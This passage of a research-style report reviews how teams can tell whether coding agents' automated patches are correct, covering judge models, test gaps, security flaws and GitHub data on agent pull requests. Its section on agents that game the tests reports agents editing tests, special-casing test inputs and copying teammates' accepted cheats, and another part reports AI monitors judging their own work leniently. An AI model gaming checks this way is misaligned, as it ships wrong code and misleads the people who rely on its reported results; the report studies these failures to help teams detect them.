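Loops are a clearer sign of failure. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) identifies repeated searching as the best clue among the patterns it examined, because repeated searching was common and linked to failed runs. Mehta built a detector that looks for any three commands repeated in sequence at least three times. It caught all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted a patch and raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. Catching those five runs saves money but doesn't prevent a bad merge, because they had no patch to merge.

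Other signs of failure appear late or not at all. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and found that the decisive error came at about step 7 in the median run, while the first visible sign came around step 16. That delay is acceptable for a filter that acts only at the merge, but too long for a monitor meant to stop bad runs early.

A model trained on whole records might find subtler patterns, and Shi and Assunção tested several such predictors on 3,492 runs by seven models. The two main versions predicted the outcome after 20 steps, one using the whole run so far and the other using only the last eight steps, and reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. A simple difficulty score, the share of 16 other models that failed the same issue, reached 0.92 without using any data from the run. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for issue difficulty and model identity, the record of the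 run did not measurably improve the predictions.

They conclude that such alarms are a poor basis for retrying, because the alarms mostly flag issues on which a retry would fail too. This matters less for merging, because the pipeline can hold back a patch when a signal shows that the issue is hard, even without information about that particular run. The difficulty score depends on results from 16 other models, which a team won't have for a new build failure, but the team could use its own success rate on each type of fault as a rough substitute. The predictors were also fairly simple and used only part of each run, so the result doesn't rule out a better one.

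### Google's two filters

The most detailed industrial test of a second model as judge comes from Google. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tests one filter that runs before the company's repair agent starts and another that runs after it finishes.

The earlier filter, bug abstention, reads only the bug report. Its prompt gives the model five guidelines for judging the bug, such as considering whether the report describes a clear problem and whether a small, local fix seems likely. The model answers "success" or "failure", and the system skips the bug if the model assigned "success" a probability below 50%.

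The later filter, patch validation, works in several steps:

1. The system builds the code and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files. It rejects patches that fail.
2. It also rejects any run in which the agent's last test command failed.
3. A model reads the bug report and the original versions of the edited files, and writes a specification of what a correct fix should do.
4. Another call to the model compares the patch and its test results with the specification. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a score based on the probabilities of the words in its answer.

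Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 human-reported bugs, with 20 repair attempts each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test the agent never saw.

| Filters | Bugs with a patch left | Success rate of one patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, then the judge's verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, then the top 25% of scores | 25 | 35% |
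| Abstention, then the top 10% of scores | 12 | 53% |

A judge that read the whole run but had no specification from step 3 accepted 64% of the wrong patches, compared with 28% for the judge that had one. Accepting only patches with scores in the top 10% cut this to 4%, close to the shop's 2% target. But stricter filtering also discards good patches, and the abstention filter alone turned away nearly two-thirds of the bugs that the agent could have fixed in at least one attempt.

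The strictest setting raised the odds of a right patch roughly ninefold, from about one to eight to slightly better than even. The shop would need to raise the odds 42-fold to go from 70% right to 99%. Cambronero and colleagues at Google had the more modest aim of sparing human reviewers from reading hopeless patches, and a person still had to approve any that remained.

The filters helped less where good tests already existed. Cambronero and colleagues also used 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it. Of the patches that passed this test, 50% were acceptable, and filtering them with the same judge at its strictest setting raised that to 62%. The judge didn't help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once. The researchers suggest that a patch which adds a lock stops the race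 and so passes the judge, but may make more of the program wait than a Google developer would accept.

That result is the closest to a CI pipeline, where a failing test starts the agent and then filters out obviously wrong patches before the judge sees them. The judge did better on 198 Java crashes from a live deployment, which came with a stack trace but often no test. There it raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a late-2026 model should catch more wrong patches. But newer agents may also write wrong patches that are harder to catch, so the net gain is difficult to predict.

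### Fixing what is already fixed

Agents sometimes patch code that is already correct. Mehta applied the correct fix to the codebase for each of ten tasks, then gave four agents the original bug report, with five runs per task. The right response was to submit no patch, but each agent edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

Agents did somewhat better in a larger experiment. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 200 tasks in which the bug had already been fixed, and the agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to tests and documentation, while Mehta counted any patch. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and others confirmed that it was gone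 but edited the code anyway.

The wording of the instructions had a strong effect:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug was not enough. It also needed permission to do nothing. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

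Permission to abstain can make agents more likely to leave broken code unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a fix that didn't work. Given only the bug report, Claude wrongly left the broken code alone in 70.7% of these cases. Permission to abstain raised this to 81.3%, and raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 77.3% to 93.6%. The instruction did not reduce success on ordinary bugs, so the problem seems specific to code that looks as though someone has already repaired it.

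A CI pipeline produces many false alarms from flaky tests, timeouts and package servers that are briefly down. If 30 of the shop's next 100 failed builds are false alarms and the agent edits the code in half of them, it will write 15 needless patches. All 15 will probably pass the tests, because the code was already right and the original failure won't recur. Each patch will then look like a successful repair, so the pipeline's records will overstate how well the agent is doing.

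The simplest protection is to rerun the failed build on the unchanged code, several times if the test is known to be flaky, and start the agent only if the failure persists. This costs less than asking any model to judge the failure, and it doesn't depend on the agent stopping on its own.

### Predicting incidents at Meta

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, whereas the filters described so far try to judge whether a patch is correct. Meta fine-tuned Llama, its own language model, to read a code change and its metadata, return a risk score and highlight the snippets that look risky. Training such a model requires a long record of past changes and the incidents traced to them, which few companies have. Among other things, Meta uses the score to let low-risk changes land during busy periods when some teams used to freeze the code.

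Incidents are much rarer than wrong patches, so a fairly weak signal can still be useful. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, and that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those. People would review 1,000 changes, 988 of them harmless, and prevent 12 incidents. The other 9,000 changes would merge and cause eight incidents, or about one per 1,100 changes, compared with one per 500 if everything merged. This filter accepts 40% of the harmful changes, twice the share of wrong patches that the shop's filter accepts, and the remaining incident rate is low mainly because it was low to start with.

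A low risk score is weak evidence that a patch is correct. The shop's delivery fault, for example, causes no crash and might never become an incident. A score trained mostly on human-written changes may also work poorly on agents' patches, particularly if the metadata describes the author's experience. CI repairs often involve configuration files too. Meta has built separate models to predict the risk of configuration changes, and describes that work as less advanced.

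### When author and judge share blind spots

If one filter isn't strict enough, the shop could require approval from two. Suppose each accepts 90% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they accept 81% of the right patches and 4% of the wrong ones, and the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 8.7% to 2.1%. But if the second filter accepts 80% of the wrong patches that the first accepted, that share is still 7.8%, and the shop loses 63 more right patches than it would with one filter.

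Evidence on current models points towards the worse case. Before any attempt, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed on the predicted outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Some of this agreement is probably shared optimism, since models that expect to succeed on almost every task will nearly always agree. When the researchers asked the models to look for bugs in finished patches, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and still only 38% of those agreements were right.

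Models also fail on many of the same problems. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of all failures came from 64 issues that none of the seven models solved, and the silent failures Mehta reported overlapped heavily between models. A judge may recognise a bad fix to a problem it could not have solved itself. But if it misreads the bug report in the same way as the model that wrote the patch, it will judge a wrong patch to be correct. Cambronero and colleagues acknowledge that Google's design carries this risk, because its judge relies on a specification that can be wrong.

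Using the same model to write and judge patches can add a further bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge their own work more leniently, in tests that included patches for SWE-bench issues. In Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Every combination of author and judge was overconfident, so choosing a judge from another company removes at most part of the overconfidence.

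Before relying on a second judge, a team can measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. This requires a set of past patches that passed the tests but later proved wrong. Of the patches in that set that the first judge approved, the team counts how many the second also approves. The second judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because it includes easy patches that any competent judge would get right.

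## What do passing tests miss?

A pipeline needs filters like these because its tests let some wrong patches through. Suppose the shop's faulty delivery code looks like this:

```python
def delivery_rate(items):
    if items < 10:      # should be: items <= 10
        return LOW
    return HIGH
```

The shop's three tests check that orders of 3 and 10 items get the low rate and that an order of 20 gets the high rate. Only the test for 10 fails. An agent could correctly change the condition to `items <= 10`. It could also change it to `items < 20`, which passes all three tests but undercharges every order of 11 to 19 items.

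Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it fixes the fault without breaking anything else. In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) describe a system that patches security flaws without human help. They aim mainly for plausible patches because they consider it extremely difficult to check correctness automatically in large programs.

The distinction between passing tests and being correct comes from research on program repair in the 2010s. GenProg, an early repair tool, mutated and recombined a program's existing code until the tests passed. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches that GenProg and two similar tools had produced. Nearly all were wrong, and most had the same effect as deleting functionality. The MIT team built a tool called Kali that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many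 correct patches as the other three. Repairnator had the same problem a few years later, and its team thought most of its patches weren't worth proposing.

Language models write much better patches, but pipelines still judge them with the same kind of tests. Some of the agents in *PATCHISLAND* worked quickly but tended to remove a function or make it return early, which passes if a project has few tests. If every agent had run at once and the system had taken the first plausible patch, most accepted patches would have come from these fast, careless agents. The team therefore runs the more careful agents first. Benchmark tests have gaps too. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the problem that engineers in OpenAI's audit named most often was low test coverage, which means that an incomplete fix could pass.

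A team can look for such gaps with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to working code and reruns the tests. If it changes `<= 10` to `<= 15` and every test still passes, the tests have a gap, which a test with 11 items would close. Mutation testing is slow because each change needs another test run. No test can detect some changes, such as replacing `items <= 10` with `items < 11`, because the two mean the same thing for whole numbers. Mutation testing also can't reveal a rule that is missing from the code.

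### Patches that stop the crash but leave the fault

A common way to check a security patch is to rerun the input that crashed the program. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this check misses in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a method call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of call, it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine that runs the compiled code expected an array, read the wrong memory and crashed.

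The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls to other methods still crashed the program. Worse, if the first argument was an array, the program treated it as the whole list and continued with the wrong data.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how often this happens. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the true fix lies outside the functions that were running at the time of the crash, so an agent can't find it just by following the crash report. About a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark, SEC-bench, were near copies of the developers' published fixes, so the researchers also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it.

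A patch counted as correct only if it passed three kinds of check. The first used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs, to find more inputs that triggered the same flaw. The patch had to keep all of them from triggering it. Second, the patched program had to give the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a hand-checked fix. Third, it had to pass the project's own tests.

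| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

Checking only the original crash made the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked them in the wrong order, since GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only to 61.5%.

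Patches that stopped the crash but failed the other checks followed four patterns:

- The agent guards the symptom. It adds a size check or an early return where the program crashed, and other inputs reach the same fault by another route. This accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures of this kind.
- The agent changes the wrong part of the code. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop and prevented an overflow, but the program then returned a different number of faces for the model.
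- The agent deletes the feature. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.
- The agent rejects too much. It adds a check that blocks the bad input and some valid inputs as well. This was less common, because agents' checks are usually too narrow.

Comparing outputs on harmless inputs was especially useful. Without that check, the average success rate would have been 8.1 points higher. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only that check, and a manual review found all 18 were wrong. A live pipeline can't do exactly this, because it has no correct version to compare with. It can compare the patched program with the old one, but a correct patch should change some outputs, so a person or a further rule has to decide which differences are acceptable. Fuzzing also can't reach every path through a program.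 About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed.

These results come from deliberately difficult tasks. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crashing functions in only 92 of 300 cases, so an ordinary set of crashes would probably give a smaller gap. The problem still applies to any CI failure, because a failing test also shows where the program went wrong, but not necessarily why.

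### Vulnerabilities that no test checks for

Ordinary tests use the inputs that customers are likely to send, but attackers send other ones. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for patches that passed functional checks but were insecure. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks, all with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. A security scanner and a scoring rule for exploitable code flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed that 170 were insecure. Bai and colleagues call these silent failures, but unlike Mehta's silent semantic failures, these patches pass the tests.

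| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary defence | 82 (48.2%) |
| The agent added a new vulnerability | 52 (30.6%) |
| The agent added a defence that an attacker could get around | 36 (21.2%) |

In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. In ten other cases, agents wrote a password or signing key directly into the code.

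Some frameworks had a reviewer agent, but it rarely noticed the problem. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks left the same type of vulnerability, and those cases account for 107 of the 170. The shared model is one likely reason, though the frameworks also shared the tasks and most of the prompts.

The 170 cases don't give a failure rate for current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026 and the researchers chose some tasks expecting them to reveal new kinds of failure. The study is more useful for judging the obvious remedy, which is to block patches that a security scanner flags. The screening flagged roughly one harmless patch for every two insecure ones. Many of its checks look for known dangerous patterns, so it would probably miss a flaw that depends on the shop's own rules, such as letting one customer open another's invoice.

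Stronger models still struggle when nobody tells them where the flaw is. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, each in two scaffolds, on 353 small software projects. AI agents had written the projects and planted several vulnerabilities in each, and every project still passed its functional tests. The models had to find and repair all the vulnerabilities, and hidden tests then checked whether any could still be exploited. GLM-5.3 did best, with complete repairs in 28.33% of its runs, compared with 26.06% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

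The scoring is strict, since an agent that repairs four flaws out of five fails the task. Average scores, which give partial credit, rose from 44.5 out of 100 before repair to as much as 76.43 after it. The projects are synthetic, with a median of about 1,000 lines of code. A CI agent usually starts with a specific failure and wouldn't have to search a whole project for unknown flaws. But it may edit code that contains such a flaw, and passing functional tests wouldn't reveal it.

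Hidden exploit tests are a good check for flaws a team has already thought of, but they take a lot of work to write and miss some incomplete repairs. Of 100 patches that passed all of SecProbe's tests, security experts judged eight incomplete. The true number may be higher, because the experts saw only the patches on which two AI judges had disagreed.

### When plausible patches are nearly all correct

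*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. The researchers tested six repair systems on 100 real vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. The best, OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 51 patches that stopped the known attack. Of these, 43 also passed the project's ordinary tests, and two of the researchers judged 41 of the 43 correct after comparing them with the developers' fixes. Across all six systems, 98 of the 104 patches that stopped the attack and passed the ordinary tests were correct.

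The tests were strong. The developers who fixed each vulnerability had also written a test for it. Bui and colleagues confirmed by hand that the test checked for the security problem itself, ran the code the fix had changed, and matched the published description of the flaw. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Each patch also had to pass the project's other tests, and 15 of the 119 patches that had stopped the attack failed them.

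Tests that agents write often fall short of this standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only one in nine of agents' fixes for slow code included a speed test. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. A pipeline can enforce part of the Vul4Py standard by running each new test on the old code and rejecting any test that passes. But a test can fail on the old code for the wrong reason, so Bui and colleagues also read their tests.

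The tests may not fully explain this result. Bui and colleagues told every system which files and lines the developers had changed. Half of Codex's failures in PatchBench came from guarding the place where the program crashed, and this hint would prevent many of them. A CI agent rarely gets such a hint. The study also included only vulnerabilities for which developers had written a test, and these may be easier to test than most. When a test fails in CI, the agent can use that test to check its fix and the rest of the suite to check for side effects, much as in Vul4Py, but usually nobody has checked that the failing test is a good one.

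| Study | What the patches had passed | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (Codex only) | The original crash | 39% |
| Bui and colleagues | The attack test | At most 18% |
| Bui and colleagues | The attack test and the project's tests | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues (Codex only) | Fuzzing, output comparison and the project's tests | 7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Hidden attack tests and functional tests | At least 8% |

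These studies used different models, languages and standards of correctness, so the similar figures in the last three rows may be a coincidence. But all three used better tests than most companies have, and in each study those tests let through several times as many wrong patches as the shop's 1% target allows.

### Patches that work but that maintainers would reject

A patch can behave correctly and still be a bad addition to the codebase, for example because it duplicates an existing function. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this and other problems would stop a merge. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

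The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

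Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases, they said the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue, even though the tests had passed. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, and the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The single attempt is fairly realistic for unattended patching, because no reviewer asks for a second version. The maintainers reviewed the patches without CI results. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later agents may do considerably better. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but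 the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date.

The usual automatic check for code quality is a linter, which catches untidy code better than badly designed code. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared solutions by 20 models with human solutions to the same tasks. Fifteen of the models scored better than the humans on Pylint, a linter that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 scored worse on a maintainability index, which penalises complicated logic. A team could also reject patches that score poorly on such an index, but the index would not detect a patch that duplicates an existing function or departs from the project's usual way of handling errors.

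### Breakage in later changes

Badly structured code causes most of its problems when somebody has to change it again. A benchmark that tests only one patch can't measure this, so Chen and colleagues designed SWE-CI to make agents build on their own earlier changes. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent starts with an old version of a real Python project and works toward a later one. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart.

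The agents have at most 20 rounds to bring the code up to the later version. In each round, an architect agent checks which of that version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A programmer agent then edits the code to meet them, and the benchmark runs the tests again. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a larger release of the benchmark, with 226 tasks.

For each round *i*, let *aᵢ* be the agents' progress, from 0 if they pass only as many tests as the old version did to 1 if they pass as many as the later version. If they fall below the starting point, *aᵢ* is negative. The overall score is a weighted average:

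EvoScore = Σ γⁱ*aᵢ* / Σ γⁱ

When γ is 1, every round counts equally. When γ is larger, later rounds count for more, so an agent loses more if quick early fixes make the code harder to extend. As Chen and colleagues raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of their tasks without causing one, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed more than half. The risk from a single patch can be much lower than these figures suggest. If a model uses all 20 rounds and has the same independent chance of a regression in each, a chance of about 7% per round would leave only a quarter of tasks free of regressions. But even a small risk per patch adds up in a codebase that accepts thousands of them.

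An ordinary pipeline would block some of these regressions, because it runs the full test suite before merging. SWE-CI did not let the programmer agent run tests before finishing a round, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. However, some of the tests were written later in the project's history, so the real developers would not yet have had them and would have missed the same breakage.

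Before trusting an agent, a team can take an old version of its own code, have the agent make the changes that followed, and run the tests that developers wrote later. This works less well if the developers have since changed how a feature should behave, because a patch that was right at the time may then fail the later tests.

### Agents that game the tests

In the shop's `items < 20` patch, the agent may have guessed the wrong rule. An agent can also get a test to pass without attempting the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The agent can tamper with the tests, for example by skipping one or changing its expected result, or it can write code that works only for the inputs the tests use.

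*Truthgate* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks no model can pass without cheating. Frontier models often passed them, especially those adapted from SWE-bench. The models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or redefined when two values count as equal.

A pipeline can prevent the simplest kind of tampering by undoing the agent's edits to existing tests before the final check. But this also blocks legitimate patches that have to update a test because the required behaviour has changed, and it doesn't stop the agent from adding special cases to the source code to pass the tests.

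A check for special cases can look for expected test results copied into the program, or for code that detects whether a test is running. *TestJack* (2026) lists such signs and suggests changing a suspicious input slightly to see whether the code still works. If a patch returns the right total only for the exact basket in the shop's test, swapping one item will expose it. Hidden tests catch such patches more generally, since an agent can't tailor its code to inputs it has never seen. They gradually become less useful if the pipeline reports which ones failed and lets the agent retry, because each failure reveals something about the test.

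Gaming can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, varying how much of their teammates' work the agents could see.

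In the first experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents did without it. Telling a CI agent to "make the build pass" might have a similar effect, but Vaid did not test that wording.

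Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats and their verdicts in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

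The habit was weaker when agents moved to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in the much older GPT-4.1. Every task had a faulty test that made honest success impossible. This is unusual in real pipelines, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat there.

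The finding matters for unattended patching because a codebase resembles the shared record in the experiments. Agents read existing code before they write more, and all of that code has passed the pipeline's checks. If a patch with a special case for a test is merged, later agents may treat it as an acceptable method. A team that finds such a patch should remove it and repair the test that prompted it. Warnings also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second warning. A warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated.

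### Flaky tests

A flaky test can trigger needless repairs, and it can also mislead an agent during a necessary one. The agent may spoil a correct patch because the test failed, or submit a wrong one because it passed.

The test gate can also give different results for the same code. Suppose the shop has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in every 1,000 runs. About 63% of builds would then fail even if the code were perfect (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Many teams therefore rerun failed tests and accept the patch if they pass. But a bad patch can cause an intermittent fault, such as two parts of the program updating an order at once. If that fault makes a test fail on half its runs, and the pipeline allows three attempts, the patch has an 87.5% chance of being accepted.

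A better rule is to run the failed test equally often on the old code and the patched code. If it fails in five of ten runs with the patch and in none without it, the patch probably caused the failures. Rare failures are harder to detect. Shen and colleagues ran their reference programs three times and discarded any input whose output varied, but three runs have only about a 14% chance of catching a test that fails 5% of the time.

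Test results that an agent reports from its own sandbox need the same caution. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reran agents' own tests on 2,945 patches that had solved their tasks, and the tests failed on 450 (15%). Possible causes include flaky tests, code edits the agent made after its last test run, and the agent's deletion of a file that the test needed. Whatever the cause, the CI run on a clean machine is the result to rely on.

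Some teams quarantine flaky tests so that they still run but can't block a merge. This stops false alarms from blocking merges, but it also lets real failures through. If a quarantined test is the only one that checks what happens when two customers order the last item at the same moment, an agent can break that behaviour and every remaining test will pass.

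## What goes wrong when agent changes reach real repositories?

Unlike benchmarks, GitHub's public history gives some evidence of how often wrong patches get into working projects and what happens to them afterwards. It records who opened each pull request, whether it was merged and which later commits changed the same code. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of nearly a million pull requests by coding agents.

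*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, which five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). It compared them with 4,027 human pull requests from projects that also received agents' work.

| Author | Pull requests merged | Merged pull requests with signs of a revert within 90 days |
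|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 76.4% | 11.5% |

Overall, 71.5% of the agents' pull requests were merged, but the rate varied with the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which uses the same pull requests, reports merge rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for CI changes and 64% for bug fixes.

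Merge rates are a poor guide to patch quality, because maintainers often reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that only 35.7% of the rejections examined in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reflected a clear failure by the agent. Merge rates can also overstate how well an agent performs, because the data leave out patches that a developer looked at and discarded before opening a pull request.

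### Reverts and later fixes

The revert rates in the table look high, probably because Kraishan counted commits with revert-style messages that touched the pull request's most-changed file, even if they undid someone else's change to that file. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measured reverts of individual commits and found much lower rates, 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for humans. The rate for OpenHands, another agent, was 34% higher than the human rate. Neither study suggests that developers generally revert agents' changes more often than human ones.

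Developers can also leave a faulty patch in place and repair it. For each merged agent pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for candidate fixes, which were later pull requests that carried a "fix" label, merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They used human annotators and an AI judge to decide whether each candidate repaired the agent's change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

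Within the same projects and period, agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of later receiving a verified fix compared with human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within a week, and 69.6% of the fixes to agents' patches were written by the same agent. The true rates are probably higher, because the method does not count repairs in other files, repairs after 30 days or faults that nobody noticed.

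Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data but the highest rate of verified fixes here, at 5.5%, so a team shouldn't rank agents on either measure alone. The number of commits is more useful for a pipeline. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so a pipeline could hold back patches that took unusually many attempts.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects until May 2026, so their data include newer agents. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human lines, but more of the changes to agents' lines were bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' commits also introduced high-severity security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line. The difference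 in reverts was not significant.

Findings about how long agent-written code survives depend on the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves to another file. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that later commits changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

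Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data. The result for bug fixes depended on how they identified bug-fix commits. This problem affects the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues less, because they checked that each fix addressed the earlier change. On balance, agents' patches probably need somewhat more repair than human ones, at least for the agents of 2025.

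The human comparison group may include agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identified 27,842 pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement and 10,779 with disclosed involvement. Mislabelled agent code would make human and agent code look more alike than they are.

### How many of these patches did anyone read?

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted silent merges, in which no person other than the author reviewed or commented on the pull request. For agents' pull requests from June and July 2025, the share was 79.3% in the AIDev dataset and 49.0% in the MOSAIC-3M dataset. Codex accounted for 90.2% of the silent merges in AIDev, so the higher figure mostly reflects how Codex was used.

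Agents' pull requests may also get less scrutiny than human ones, but the evidence is mixed. Soualhi and Suleiman found that, among contributors without write access to the project, 82.7% of human pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests within the same projects and finds almost no gap, with people taking part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. Soualhi and Suleiman adjusted for a project's popularity but not for the project itself, so part of their gap may arise because people use agents more in projects that review less.

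When an agent's pull request is merged without a recorded review, the developer who started the agent may still have read the patch, since GitHub doesn't record that. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 merged agent pull requests, 0.24% of the total, with an automated account as the approver, and a person had already completed a review in 33 of them. The field data therefore cover patches that people chose to merge, often with no recorded review, and give almost no evidence about pipelines that merge patches automatically.

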